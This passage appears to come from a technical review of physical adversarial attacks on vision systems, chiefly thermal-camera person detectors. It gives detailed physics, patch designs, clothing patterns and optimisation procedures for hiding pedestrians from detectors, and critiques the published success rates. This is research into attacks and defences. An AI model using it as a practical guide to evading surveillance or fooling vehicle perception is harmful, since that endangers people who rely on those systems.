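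None of the three sign studies tested a production vehicle or a carmaker's software. *Invisible Reflections* covers four cameras, one with its filter removed, as well as small sign classifiers and the detectors Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3 and YOLOv5. Zimmer and colleagues used classifiers for German and American signs and the detectors YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN. Kühr and colleagues used twelve models, two of them detectors. In the driving tests where the attacker chose the misreading, the classifier received frames that contained only the sign, so these tests skipped the step in which a car has to find the sign. The complete Tesla of 2021 is the only production car in this wider area of research, and its software is now several years old.

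A map of speed limits and stop signs could catch some of these errors. Zimmer and colleagues object that maps are often missing or out of date on new roads and at construction sites. They also expect a car to brake if it reads 20 km/h where its map lists 80, but they didn't test this. A car that always obeys the lower of the two limits is safe from a sign misread as a higher limit, but it will still slow down for one misread as a lower limit. A stop sign on the map protects a car that misses the real one, as long as the car gives the map priority.

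Other sensors help less with signs than with obstacles. Radar or lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, could show that a pedestrian in the camera's picture isn't there. But neither can read a number printed on a flat plate, and Wang and colleagues conclude that a car has to rely on its cameras for colour and texture. Using several cameras doesn't help either if none has an infrared filter, because the altered sign looks much the same to all of them.

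## What a thermal camera measures and which materials change it

A thermal camera doesn't record near infrared, so an attacker trying to fool one has to change the heat radiation that reaches it from a person or vehicle. That radiation depends on how warm the surface is, what it is made of and what it reflects, and the camera receives the emitted and reflected heat as a single signal.

### Emitted and reflected heat

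An opaque surface absorbs part of the heat radiation that falls on it and reflects the rest. By Kirchhoff's law, a surface emits as well as it absorbs, so one with emissivity $\varepsilon$ reflects a share $1-\varepsilon$. Usamentiaga, Venegas and colleagues (2014), in *Infrared Thermography for Temperature Measurement and Non-Destructive Testing*, combine the two parts. Without a small term for the air in between, the radiation $W$ that leaves each square metre is

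$$W=\varepsilon\,\sigma\,T_{obj}^4+(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma\,T_{refl}^4,$$

where $T_{obj}$ is the temperature of the surface, $T_{refl}$ that of the surroundings it reflects (both in kelvin) and $\sigma$ a physical constant. This is the grey-body relation. It treats emissivity as the same at every wavelength, which is roughly true of solids within a camera's band.

The apparent temperature is the temperature at which a perfect emitter would send out the same $W$:

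$$T_{app}=\big(\varepsilon\,T_{obj}^4+(1-\varepsilon)\,T_{refl}^4\big)^{1/4}.$$

Take a surface at 30 °C (303.15 K) with emissivity 0.1, facing surroundings at 10 °C (283.15 K):

$$T_{app}=\big(0.1\times303.15^4+0.9\times283.15^4\big)^{1/4}\approx285.3\ \text{K}\approx12\ ^\circ\text{C}.$$

A surface with emissivity 0.95, which is typical of skin and cloth, would read about 29 °C in the same place.

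The relation is an approximation because the fourth-power law covers radiation at all wavelengths, while the camera records only a band of them. *Emissivity Correction Changes the Maintenance Decision* (Ullah, Ullah and colleagues, 2026), a study of thermal pictures of electricity substations, instead uses a calibration function based on Planck's law. The choice matters little in this example, since Planck's law at 10 micrometres also gives 12 °C.

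When the temperatures are fairly close together, a simpler rule is accurate enough:

$$T_{app}\approx T_{refl}+\varepsilon\,(T_{obj}-T_{refl}).$$

Two materials at the same true temperature therefore differ in apparent temperature by about $\Delta\varepsilon\,(T_{obj}-T_{refl})$, where $\Delta\varepsilon$ is the difference between their emissivities. Ullah and colleagues calculate that parts with emissivities of 0.3 and 0.9 appear to differ by 24.0 °C when both are at 60 °C, and by 12.3 °C when both are at 40 °C. With surroundings at 20 °C, the formula gives 24 °C and 12 °C. The apparent difference disappears if the surroundings are as warm as the surface.

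Outdoors, the sky is often the coldest thing a surface reflects. In the substation pictures, the sky's apparent temperature ranged from about −22 to +21 °C. If the surface in the example reflected only sky, it would appear to be about −15 °C under the coldest sky and about 22 °C under the warmest. Clothing on an upright person reflects a mixture of sky, ground and buildings, so its apparent temperature would be less extreme.

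### Automatic gain

In a common type of thermal camera, each detector element changes its electrical resistance as it warms. The camera's own parts also radiate, and *Dual Band Thermal Videography* (2025) includes the optics and internal components in its model of the signal. According to Usamentiaga and colleagues, cameras typically digitise the signal into 16,384 levels. Detection software usually receives an image with only 256 grey levels.

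Most cameras convert one scale into the other by automatic gain, which adapts to whatever is in view. In the simplest version, the camera finds the lowest and highest signals in the frame, $S_{lo}$ and $S_{hi}$, and gives each pixel the grey level

$$v=255\,\frac{S-S_{lo}}{S_{hi}-S_{lo}}.$$

Suppose a scene runs from 0 to 35 °C and, for simplicity, the signal rises in proportion to temperature. A coat at 20 °C gets grey level 146 and the wall behind it, at 10 °C, gets 73. Then a lorry with an exhaust pipe at 80 °C drives into view. The coat drops to 64 and the wall to 32, so the contrast between them falls by more than half, although neither has changed temperature.

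Real cameras often ignore the most extreme pixels, limit the gain or assign more grey levels to the temperatures that fill most of the picture. A small exhaust pipe might then make little difference, so its effect has to be measured on the particular camera. On a foggy night when everything in view lies within a 2 °C range, the camera stretches that range over the whole grey scale, and sensor noise of 0.05 °C amounts to about six grey levels.

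Automatic gain affects attacks because they are usually computed for fixed grey levels. *AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) varied the grey level of a simulated patch. The attack success rate was 82.44% for black, 60.39% for white and 34.78% for a grey close to that of the background. In a similar simulation in *Thermal Topology Collapse*, the rate was between 51.59% and 62.42% at all six grey levels tried. A change of gain could therefore greatly weaken one pattern and barely affect another. A tester should use the camera's normal gain setting and include something hot and something cold in some of the scenes.

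### Shape, size and position

A thermal image has no colour, and a simple carrier adds only one or two new apparent temperatures to a body, so an attacker has very few grey levels to choose from. Fine detail is also hard to produce, because heat spreads sideways through a material and the camera blurs any detail that remains.

Ullah and colleagues model that blur at an edge. A pixel at a distance $x$ from the edge receives the following share of its signal from the wrong side:

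$$c(x)=\tfrac12\,\operatorname{erfc}\!\Big(\frac{x}{\sigma_b\sqrt2}\Big).$$

Here $\sigma_b$ is the width of the camera's blur and erfc is a standard function that falls from 1 towards 0. The share is 50% at the edge, 16% at a distance of $\sigma_b$ and 2% at $2\sigma_b$. At the centre of a stripe $2\sigma_b$ wide, each neighbour contributes 16%, so 68% of the stripe's contrast remains.

A thermal camera picks up less detail at greater distances. If a camera with 384 pixels across has a 45-degree field of view, each pixel covers about 2 centimetres at 10 metres and more than 6 centimetres at 30 metres. A pattern of 3-centimetre squares might be visible at 10 metres but not at 30.

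The attacker can adjust only the shape, size and position of a few warm or cold areas. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, enlarging the patch from 0.18 to 0.28 on their relative scale raised the attack success rate from 46.77% to 89.43%. A finer grid of 8 by 6 squares did better than one of 6 by 4, but an even finer grid of 11 by 9 lowered the rate by 18%. Chen and colleagues attribute this drop to the search getting stuck on poor solutions.

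### Carriers compared

Carriers either change the true temperature of a surface or change its emissivity.

| Carrier | What it changes | Power | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat sources, such as bulbs or heating films | Raises true temperature | Continuous | Blurred edges; wind cools them; batteries run down |
| Cooling elements and cold packs | Lowers true temperature | Continuous for powered coolers; none for cold packs | Blurred edges; cold packs warm up; a fixed temperature suits only some weather |
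| Insulation | Brings the outer surface closer to air temperature | None | Drifts after the wearer puts it on; little contrast on hot days |
| Low-emissivity surfaces, such as bare metal | Replaces most emitted heat with reflected heat | None | Contrast depends on the surroundings; dirt, water and weathering raise emissivity |
| Electrically tuned emissivity | Varies the share of reflected heat | Needed to change the pattern | Small contrast so far; complex hardware |

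A heat source settles at the temperature where it loses heat as fast as it produces it. If $P$ is its power, $A$ its surface area and $h$ a number for how easily heat escapes, it ends up warmer than the air by

$$T-T_{air}=\frac{P}{hA}.$$

Wind that doubles $h$ halves this difference, so a pattern tuned indoors can lose contrast outdoors. Zhu and colleagues' bulb board drew up to 22 watts, and an hour at that power uses more energy than a typical phone battery holds.

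Powered cooling elements also release the heat they remove, usually from a warm side that the wearer must keep out of view. Cold packs avoid this problem. *Thermal Topology Collapse* reports that its cold patches stay at about 24 °C for up to 10 hours. A patch at that temperature looks dark against bare skin at 32 °C. But it would disappear against clothing whose outer surface is also at 24 °C, as may happen on a mild day, and would show up as a warm spot on a winter coat at 8 °C.

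Insulation works differently, by slowing the flow of heat from the body. With $R$ for the resistance of each layer to heat flow, the outer surface settles at

$$T_s=T_{air}+(T_{skin}-T_{air})\,\frac{R_{air}}{R_{air}+R_{cloth}+R_{ins}}.$$

Suppose the skin is at 33 °C, the outside air is at 13 °C, and the clothing and the thin layer of air next to it resist heat equally. The clothing's outer surface settles at 23 °C. If an insulating patch with twice the resistance of the clothing is placed over it, the patch's outer surface settles at 18 °C, a contrast of 5 °C. If the air is at 30 °C, the contrast shrinks to less than 1 °C.

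The patch takes time to reach a steady temperature. If it starts at the temperature of the outside air, the contrast is 10 °C when the wearer puts it on and then falls to 5 °C. If it comes from a room at 21 °C, the contrast starts at 2 °C and grows. A short video made just after dressing may therefore overstate or understate the attack's effect, so a test report should state how long the wearer was outside before filming.

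### Carriers based on emissivity

Low-emissivity surfaces need no power, and their edges are sharper because emissivity changes abruptly where one material ends. Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue in *MEC-Patch* that a change in air temperature scales all the emitted radiation by the same factor, so a pattern of different materials keeps its relative contrast. Emissivity varies much less with wind and sunlight than temperature does. But their formula leaves out reflected heat because they assume that a surface's own emission dominates when it is warmer than its surroundings. That assumption fails for the polished aluminium in their design, which has an emissivity of 0.15. At 30 °C, in surroundings at 20 °C, it reflects about five times as much heat as it emits. Its contrast with other materials therefore depends on what it reflects, and their tests in simulated scenes can't establish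 how well the patches work in changing weather.

Emissivity can also change with age. Ullah and colleagues cite values near 0.1 for clean aluminium and 0.85 to 0.98 for heavily weathered outdoor metal. A film of rainwater also raises the emissivity of metal, since water emits thermal infrared almost perfectly.

Chen and colleagues built the electrically tuned version, an array of 24 elements whose emissivity can change by 0.32. The apparent temperatures of its two states differed by 2 to 3 °C. By the rule above, that corresponds to a surface about 6 to 9 °C warmer than its surroundings. If the surface were only 2 °C warmer, the contrast would be about 0.6 °C.

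Such an array lets the wearer switch patterns when the background changes. With the pattern computed for open country, it hid people from the detector in 82.35% of cases there but in only 41.67% in a city. The pattern computed for cities raised the urban rate to 56.25%. Fixed patches of foil and tape did better when they matched the setting, with 91.18% in open country and 80.43% in the city, probably because the array has less contrast and a coarser grid. The abstract's figure of 91.55% for switching patterns does not appear in any of the paper's results tables.

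### Hiding a body and misleading software

Lowering a body's contrast with its background hides it from both the software and a guard watching the screen, while an adversarial pattern misleads the software but leaves the body visible to the guard. Retraining the software may help against a pattern. If the body blends completely into the background, however, the picture contains nothing to detect, and the system needs another kind of sensor.

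Hiding a person from a thermal camera is difficult because typical cameras can resolve differences of 0.02 to 0.05 °C. The person's whole outline, including the face and hands, has to match the background closely, and the background changes as the person walks. A resting adult also gives off about 100 watts of heat, which has to escape somewhere.

Making a body look as cold as possible doesn't reliably hide it from a thermal camera. In an outdoor thermal image in *Broadband directional control of thermal emission* (2020), a metal support that reflected the sky looked cold from every angle. A person covered in such a material and standing in front of a wall at 10 °C could appear as a dark shape instead of a bright one. Software trained only on warm bodies might miss that shape, but a guard watching the thermal image would probably find it more conspicuous than an ordinary pedestrian. A few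 cold patches on a warm body would probably stand out to the guard too, even if clothing hid them from passers-by.

Many published attacks probably combine the two effects, because a patch that covers much of the torso hides part of the body's heat signature whatever its pattern. Testing a blank patch of the same size helps to separate them. In filmed tests, Zhu and colleagues' bulb board reduced the detector's average precision (AP) by 34.48%, and a blank board of the same size reduced it by 14.91%. More than half of the loss therefore came from the warm pattern and the rest from covering the body. Chen and colleagues report that their simulated pattern had a 41% higher attack success rate than a plain black patch of equal size. If a plain patch does almost as well as the computed one, the detector is missing people because they are partly covered, and an attacker can exploit that without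 knowing anything about the software.

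## Patches against thermal person detectors

Zhu and colleagues built a board of small bulbs to test whether heat alone could hide a pedestrian from detection software. Later researchers replaced the bulbs with cold or warm packs and searched for the best shape and position of a few patches. Some report success rates above 90%, but the filmed tests behind those figures did not include a control like the blank board Zhu and colleagues used.

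### A board of small bulbs

Zhu and colleagues compared two kinds of patch. In the first, the computer set every pixel freely, as Thys and colleagues had done for printed patches. This produced the speckled pattern mentioned earlier. For the second, they recorded one glowing bulb with a thermal camera and found that its temperature fell off from the centre along a bell curve. The simulated patch adds up such curves on an even background:

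$$P(x,y)=\mu+\sum_{i=1}^{M}s\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-p_i)^2+(y-q_i)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $\mu$ is the background's grey level and $M$ is the number of bulbs. The height $s$ and width $\sigma$ of every curve came from the recording, so the computer could only move the bulbs' centres $(p_i,q_i)$. With 22 bulbs, it had 44 numbers to adjust.

They attacked YOLOv3, a successor to the YOLOv2 detector described earlier. They trained it on thermal street pictures from California that the camera maker FLIR published, keeping only the 1,011 pictures with a person more than 120 pixels tall. With FLIR's camera, an adult of average height appears that tall at about 11 metres, so the detector learned mostly from people nearer than that. Chengyin Hu's group, whose attacks are described below, later used the same selection.

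To find the positions, the computer minimised

$$L=L_{obj}+\lambda L_{tv}.$$

$L_{obj}$ is the detector's highest objectness score, averaged over many pedestrians and random changes to the patch. $L_{tv}$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth patches, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The calculation uses the network's gradients, so this was a white-box attack.

### What the blank board measures

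In simulation, the pattern of 22 bulbs reduced AP by 64.12 points, compared with 29.69 for an evenly grey patch of the same size and 25.05 for random noise. Using 36 bulbs increased the reduction only to 66.88 points. Doubling the patch's height and width increased it to 95.42, but there is no blank patch of that size for comparison, and a patch two-fifths as tall as the person covers most of the torso whatever its pattern.

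In the filmed test, several people walked the same route three times, once with the bulb board, once with a blank board and once with no board. Half of the 20 scenes were outdoors. The walkers were 3 to 15 metres from the camera and up to 45 degrees to either side, and each condition yielded 1,853 frames. The bulb board lowered the detector's AP by 34.48 points and the blank board lowered it by 14.91, so only about 20 points of the drop came from the warm pattern.

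The blank board measures how much the detector loses because a board covers the chest. Without it, a reader would credit the pattern with all 34 points lost on film, three-quarters more than it achieved. The comparison also shows that the pattern's own contribution fell from 34 points in simulation to 20 on film.

Zhu and colleagues used a blank board as a control, but they didn't build a second one with the same 22 bulbs in random positions. Without that control, it's unclear whether the computed positions mattered or whether an arbitrary arrangement would have worked as well.

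The pattern's effect also depended on the detector. In simulation, the patch computed for YOLOv3 lowered the scores of two other detectors, Cascade R-CNN and RetinaNet, by only 11.60 and 25.86 points. Zhu and colleagues then computed a new pattern against three detectors at once, not including these two. In filmed tests, it lowered Cascade R-CNN's score by 21.67 points and RetinaNet's by 25.17. They give no blank-board figures for either detector, so it isn't clear how much of those drops the pattern caused.

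### From brightness to shape

Passive patches offer few grey levels, so later searches concentrated on shape and position. *Adversarial Infrared Blocks* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes two designs of this kind. Wei, Yu and Huang (2023) optimised the outline and position of a single piece of insulation together, so that it appears in the thermal image as an irregular dark shape. Their search needs access to the detector's internals. HOTCOLD Block, by another team, places warm and cold packs inside the clothing in a layout of nine squares and needs access only to the detector's outputs.

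Hu and colleagues object that the nine squares restrict the search and that the attack works only from the front. They also reran HOTCOLD against YOLOv3 with twelve packs and measured a success rate of 64.8% on film. In a later study, the same group measured 51.6% with fourteen packs. These results differ by 13 points for the same attack on the same type of detector, so comparisons across papers need a wide margin of error.

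When Chen and colleagues retested the learnable shape in simulation against YOLOv5, it hid 23.66% of people, compared with 81.18% for their own patch and 5.43% for a randomly placed one of the same size. Developers of competing methods ran all of these comparisons, and they may have tuned their own methods more carefully.

### One search, step by step

The block attack by Hu and colleagues uses a black-box search to arrange seven small rectangles on a person's body. If the person's bounding box is 60 centimetres wide, each rectangle is about 7 centimetres long. The search chooses each rectangle's horizontal position, vertical position and angle, and whether it is hot or cold. These 28 numbers form one candidate $\theta$.

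The score is the detector's objectness for the person, averaged over random changes $t$ of viewpoint, brightness and resolution:

$$S(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[V_{obj}\big(t(x_\theta)\big)\big],$$

where $x_\theta$ is the picture with the rectangles pasted on. Lower is better for the attacker. The search is a form of differential evolution, the method that Xie and colleagues used for their ink.

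1. The program creates 100 random candidates.
2. For each one, it picks three candidates and combines them as $\theta_1+0.5\,(\theta_2-\theta_3)$. If a rectangle's horizontal position is 40 in the first, 70 in the second and 50 in the third, the new position is 50. Values outside the allowed range go back inside it.
3. Each number in the new candidate reverts to its parent's value with a probability of 0.6.
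4. The program pastes the new candidate onto the picture and asks the detector for its score.
5. The new candidate replaces its parent unless its score is higher.
6. After ten rounds, the program returns the candidate with the lowest score so far.

Ten rounds of 100 candidates would take about 1,000 queries at one query each. Hu and colleagues report an average of 473 against YOLOv3, so the program presumably stopped early once the detector missed the person. The program also runs separately for each picture, so the simulated success rate is the share of people for whom it found some arrangement that worked, whereas someone wearing the packs has to rely on a single arrangement.

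The optimised rectangles hid 49.2% of people in simulation. Rectangles in random positions, a kind of control that the bulb board lacked, hid 44.6%. The gap in AP was larger, as AP fell to 39.8% with the optimised rectangles and 57.4% with the random ones. The number and size of the rectangles mattered much more than their positions. Four short ones in the best positions hid 9.9% of people, while ten long ones in random positions hid 74.2%.

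On film, the attack had a success rate of 100% at 3.8 metres from all seven angles. The average over all 28 combinations of distance and angle was about 87%, and the lowest was 40.8%. Nobody filmed random blocks, so we can't tell from the films whether the search helped. The detector kept an AP of 58.7% from the front at 3.8 metres, despite the attack's reported 100% success rate there. AP counts boxes at every confidence threshold, so the detector probably still drew boxes around many of these people, but with a confidence too low to report. A lower threshold might have found them, but with more false alarms.

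### Lines, ellipses and grids

Tiliwalidi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Infrared Geometry*, tried simpler shapes: two lines, a triangle or an ellipse. An ellipse needs four numbers, two for its centre and two for its axes. They adjusted the shapes by particle swarm optimisation, which repeatedly moves each candidate in a group towards the best result it has found and the best the whole group has found.

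Cold patches in these shapes, filmed at 2 to 6 metres, had average success rates of 61.1% for lines, 61.2% for triangles and 96.2% for ellipses. In simulation, the ellipse hid every person after an average of 2.6 queries. The first candidates are random, so nearly any ellipse worked, and the ellipse's success is little evidence of how well the search works. A cold area that size on the torso may be enough to hide a person from this detector.

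Combining shapes made the results worse. An ellipse alone succeeded in 96.2% of cases, compared with 59.7% when combined with lines and 46.6% with a triangle. Either the shapes became smaller when combined or results vary a lot between filming sessions. Lines worked in 97.7% of cases at 5 metres but only 37.2% at 2 metres, so testing at one distance could greatly overstate or understate how well a patch works.

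The grid attack in *Multi-View Black-Box Physical Attacks on Infrared Pedestrian Detectors Using Adversarial Infrared Grid* (Tiliwalidi, Hu and Shi, 2024) has the simplest variables, with each of 64 squares either cold or empty. A genetic algorithm tests roughly 500 of the approximately $1.8\times10^{19}$ possible patterns. It starts with 50 random patterns and runs for ten rounds. In each round, it discards patterns that leave the detector more than 80% confident, swaps parts between the rest and occasionally flips a square.

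In simulation, this hid 80% of people from YOLOv3 but only 6.06% from DETR. DETR uses a transformer, a network that compares every part of the picture with every other part. The other detectors in these tests are mostly convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring pixels. For the filmed test, the researchers repeated the pattern around the clothing and tested 72 combinations of distance and angle. The success rate averaged 91.86% and was about 49% at its lowest.

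### One cold pattern for everyone

*Thermal Topology Collapse*, also from Hu's group, introduces the Universal Physical Patch Attack, which uses the same pattern for every wearer and every image. The researchers consider it the first of its kind against thermal detectors. Zhu and colleagues had already computed one bulb pattern for many pedestrians, so the attack is new mainly in combining a shared pattern with passive patches and a black-box search.

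The pattern starts as a grid of 6 by 6 cells, each cold or empty. The edges between the cells can bend, and each edge follows a quadratic Bézier curve,

$$B(t)=(1-t)^2P_0+2t(1-t)P_1+t^2P_2,\qquad 0\le t\le1,$$

which runs from corner $P_0$ to corner $P_2$ and bends towards the control point $P_1$. That point starts in the middle of the edge and can move only at right angles to it, by at most 0.45 of a cell's width. Neighbouring edges therefore can't collide. Halfway along, the edge bulges by half of the point's movement.

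On a person 1.7 metres tall, the pattern is about 43 centimetres wide and each cell about 7 centimetres, so an edge can bulge by at most 1.6 centimetres. At 10 metres, that is less than one pixel for the 384-pixel camera from the example in the previous section, so the curves can hardly matter at such distances.

The search again uses a particle swarm, with 50 candidates and ten rounds. It rates each pattern by the detector's average confidence across all pictures, after random changes of size, position and noise and simulated cloth bending. In the simulated tests, an attack succeeds if the detector finds the person without the pattern but its confidence drops below 0.5 with it.

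The researchers tested nine detectors on five thermal image datasets. Seven are convolutional (YOLOv3, YOLOF, YOLOX, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN and Libra R-CNN). The other two, DETR and Deformable DETR, use transformers. The table gives the simulated success rates.

| Collection | Main difference | Average of nine detectors | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIR v1.3 | The detectors' training source | 58.75% | 20.20% (DETR) | 89.91% (Faster R-CNN) |
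| FLIR v2 | Different sensor | 63.44% | 24.39% (Deformable DETR) | 94.78% (Faster R-CNN) |
| LLVIP | Night scenes | 72.12% | 45.45% (YOLOv3) | 97.17% (Mask R-CNN) |
| MFNet | Complex backgrounds | 77.90% | 46.83% (DETR) | 95.16% (Mask R-CNN) |
| M3FD | Varied weather | 52.59% | 12.84% (DETR) | 91.74% (Mask R-CNN) |

These averages come from 45 patterns, because the researchers computed a new one for each detector and collection, apparently using the same pictures they tested it on. They also tested the pattern for YOLOv3 and FLIR v1.3 without changing it. It hid 62.42% of people in FLIR v1.3 and an average of 49.1% in the other four collections. The 51.75% that they report as the average for transfer includes the original collection. HOTCOLD, which they adapted to use one shared pattern, averaged 36.12% on that measure. The same YOLOv3 pattern hid 63.29% of people from YOLOF and 14.30% from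 DETR, but these rates seem to count only people whom YOLOv3 had already missed.

Differences between versions of the pattern are smaller than they look. The success rates of most versions on FLIR v1.3 correspond to whole numbers out of 157 people, and 62.42% is 98 people. Particle swarm optimisation therefore succeeded on one more person than differential evolution and eleven more than a random search.

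One comparison may mix two datasets. The researchers report that more complex curves did worse, with success rates of 39% to 47%. Those rates match whole numbers of people out of 143, not 157. The YOLOv3 results on M3FD also match a total of 143, and there the simple curve succeeded only 35.66% of the time. If the complex curves were tested on M3FD, they did better than the simple one.

### The 92.59% on film

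In the physical test, the researchers took 232 images of people wearing the cold patches, at seven distances from 4.8 to 8.4 metres. The target detector was YOLOv3. The attack always worked up to 6 metres, and the success rate then fell gradually to 85.29% at 8.4 metres. The researchers attribute the drop to the person appearing smaller and blurrier.

The researchers give 92.59% as the overall rate, but the seven rates average 95.1%, or 94.8% when weighted by the number of images. The individual rates don't match the numbers of images either. At 6.6 metres, for example, the rate is 96.77%, which is 30 out of 31, but the table lists 33 images. Perhaps the researchers left out images in which they expected the detector to miss the person even without the patch. In simulation, they can check this by running the detector on the same picture without the patch, but they can't do that with a photograph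 of someone wearing it. They don't explain how they decided who counted as detectable.

This attack, the grid and the blocks all worked better on film than in simulation, although attacks usually weaken when carried out physically. The simulated tests cover many people in varied street scenes, while the films show a few wearers in a few places. The cameras also differed from the one that took the detector's training pictures, which may have lowered YOLOv3's confidence scores for everyone, with or without a patch. Films of the same people without patches and with plain cold patches would have shown how much the change of camera contributed.

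### A patch with tunable emissivity

In AdvDyn, Chen and colleagues look for a pattern of squares that brings the network's internal representation of the patched person closer to that of the background and further from that of the same person without the patch. The formulas as printed would do the opposite, so the signs or the definitions must contain an error. Each square has to end up as either low-emissivity or normal material, because the hardware allows only these two options.

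Their headline figures come from three kinds of test.

| Test | Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern pasted onto FLIR pictures | Streets | 81.18% |
| Pattern pasted onto the researchers' own pictures | Varied angles and distances | 95.59% |
| Fixed patch of foil and tape on a person | Indoors | 94.45% |
| Same fixed patch | Open country | 82.42% |
| Same fixed patch | City | 52.78% |
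| Tunable array on a person, pattern for open country | Open country | 82.35% |
| Tunable array on a person, pattern for cities | City | 56.25% |

The highest figure, 95.59%, comes from a simulation. The 76.55% in the abstract is the mean of the three rates for the fixed patch, two of which come from outdoor tests.

The tunable array can switch patterns, which should give it an advantage, but in the table it only matched the single fixed patch in open country and beat it by about 3.5 points in the city. Switching to the right pattern beat showing the wrong one by about 14 points in both places. The percentages fit test sets of as few as 51 pictures in the country and 48 in the city, and at those sizes the 14-point difference would be seven pictures in each place. Chen and colleagues chose which pattern to show, and they list sensing the surroundings automatically as future work.

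Their indoor footage is better documented than most. They recorded 24 clips of 100 frames each, at 2 to 8 metres and from three directions. They first checked the detector on people without a patch, and it found 98.7% of them. They used a confidence threshold of 0.3, which makes detection harder to evade than the 0.5 used in *Thermal Topology Collapse*.

### Do the patches break up a warm outline?

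*Thermal Topology Collapse* proposes that detectors recognise a person by a continuous warm body and outline, which the cold shapes interrupt. Its main evidence is a set of Grad-CAM maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that contribute most to the network's score. The highlights lie on the torso at first, then become faint and spread out when the pattern is added. But the pattern was designed to lower the score, and the highlights usually fade as the score falls. The maps therefore show that the attack worked on YOLOv3 but give little evidence of why it worked.

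Cells with curved edges hid 62.42% of people and cells with straight edges hid 52.23%, a difference of 16 people. This gives the outline theory some support, but the theory doesn't obviously predict the difference, because a straight-edged cold block interrupts a warm torso as thoroughly as a curved one. The colour test fits the theory less well, since the hottest-looking patches still hid 51.59% of people even though a warm patch doesn't make a gap in a warm body.

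Another explanation is that these detectors fail on anything unfamiliar. The random blocks that hid 44.6% of people covered only about 2% to 4% of each person's box, too little to conceal much of a body. YOLOv3 had been trained on a few hundred pictures, probably none of which showed a person with cold spots. Retraining on patched pictures considerably weakens all of Hu's attacks (see a later section), which fits this explanation but doesn't rule out the other. A more direct test would compare the same area of cold material placed across the edge of the shoulders and in the middle of the chest. If the outline matters, the shoulder position should hide more people.

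A detector's resistance to these patches may depend less on its type of network than on how its designers trained it. The researchers suggest that transformers resist the patches because they use information from the whole picture, and DETR was the hardest target in most of their tests. But on the night scenes of LLVIP, the hardest was YOLOv3, a convolutional network, and the patches hid 72.22% of people from Deformable DETR. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the convolutional YOLOv8 was by far the most resistant. The patches hid 23.95% of people from it, compared with 49.54% from DETR.

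Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between places to background texture. Leaves and branches produce fine detail, buildings produce long straight edges, and a pattern works best if it disturbs the features the detector relies on in that setting. In filmed tests, the fixed patch made for open country worked in 91.18% of cases there and in 31.03% in the city. However, the low-emissivity squares also reflect their surroundings, and buildings are usually warmer than open sky, so the patch would have less contrast in the city regardless of how the detector responds to straight edges. Measuring the patch's apparent temperature in both places would help to separate the two explanations.

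## Clothing and vehicle coverings that work from several angles

Someone walking past a fixed camera shows it their front, side and back within seconds, so a chest patch may hide them for only part of the way. Researchers have tried to solve this by covering a whole garment with a repeating pattern, or by computing the pattern on a three-dimensional model of the body. Most of this work comes from a group at Tsinghua University led by Xiaopei Zhu and Xiaolin Hu, which also built the bulb board.

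### A pattern that repeats

The group's first answer was *Infrared Invisible Clothing* (2022). Its pattern of insulated and bare squares looks like a QR code to a thermal camera. The computer designs one small tile, which then repeats across the cloth as on wallpaper. If the tile $B$ is $w$ wide and $h$ high, the cloth at position $(u,v)$ has the value

$$T(u,v)=B(u \bmod w,\; v \bmod h).$$

Any piece of cloth at least as large as the repeating tile contains every part of it, although the piece may start in the middle. For example, if the tile is 20 centimetres wide and a camera beside the wearer sees a strip of cloth 25 centimetres wide, that strip contains the full width of the pattern wherever it begins.

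The tile therefore has to fool the detector from any starting point. In general form, the search is

$$\min_B\; \mathbb{E}_{x,c,d}\Big[f_{obj}\big(x\oplus d(c(T))\big)\Big],$$

where $c$ cuts a random piece from the cloth, $d$ bends it, $\oplus$ pastes it onto a picture $x$ of a pedestrian and $f_{obj}$ is the detector's objectness score. Because the pattern works after random cropping, a tailor can make any garment from the cloth.

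A common way to simulate the bending is a thin plate spline, which Tiliwalidi and colleagues used for the folds in their grid clothing. The program places control points on the flat pattern and moves each one by a random amount. It then computes each new coordinate with a smooth function

$$g(x,y)=a_0+a_1x+a_2y+\sum_i w_i\,r_i^2\ln r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the distance to control point $i$. The numbers $a$ and $w$ come from a set of linear equations that force every control point to its new position. The function stretches and shifts the pattern like a rubber sheet, but it can't tuck part of the pattern behind a fold. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) judges that most such transformations don't adequately model how cloth deforms when a person changes pose.

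In filmed tests, the clothing lowered the average precision (AP) of YOLOv3 by 64.6 points. Among three control garments, clothing with a random code pattern lowered AP by 28.3 points, fully insulated clothing by 22.8 and ordinary clothing by 4.0. The computed arrangement therefore accounts for about 36 points of the loss. Insulating the whole garment had only about a third of the effect, so reduced body heat alone doesn't explain the detector's failures.

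In 2023 the group replaced the insulation with flexible heaters. *Hiding from infrared detectors in real world with adversarial clothes* reports a 66.33% drop in YOLOv3's AP, close to the earlier result.

### A body and a coat in three dimensions

The group later criticised its own 2022 method because the insulation was on the outside and looked strange, seven people needed 15 days to make the clothing, and a flat simulation differs a lot from cloth on a body. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images Based on 3D Modeling* (August 2026), Zhu, Huang and colleagues replaced the flat cloth with digital models of a person and a coat.

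Each model is a mesh, a surface made of many small flat faces. The program unfolds this surface onto a flat map, like a sewing pattern, and the researchers filled the map with real thermal photographs of the same parts of the body or coat. A grey version of an ordinary colour model would lack the uneven warmth of real clothing. The researchers photographed the coat by day and by night, both indoors and outdoors, and the program switches between the four versions at random. Rendering software can then draw the dressed figure from any direction.

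The attack uses 36 insulating squares on the inside of the coat, with 12 on the front, 12 on the back and 6 on each side. Each square has two coordinates and an angle, so there are 108 numbers to adjust. The arrangement can differ between the front, back and sides, unlike the identical tiles of the repeating texture.

At every step, the program draws the figure from a random angle between 0 and 360 degrees, at a distance of 2.5 to 5 metres, and pastes it onto a thermal street picture. It then reduces

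$$L=\max_{j\in J} f_{obj}^{(j)}+\lambda\,\max(-\bar D,\,-d).$$

$J$ contains the detector's boxes that overlap the person well enough, so the first term is the highest of their scores. The second term rewards spreading the squares out until $\bar D$, the average distance between them, reaches $d$, and is constant after that. The simulated attack success rate was 86.38% with the weight $\lambda$ at 0.1, 76.61% with $\lambda$ at 1, and 72.66% without the spreading term.

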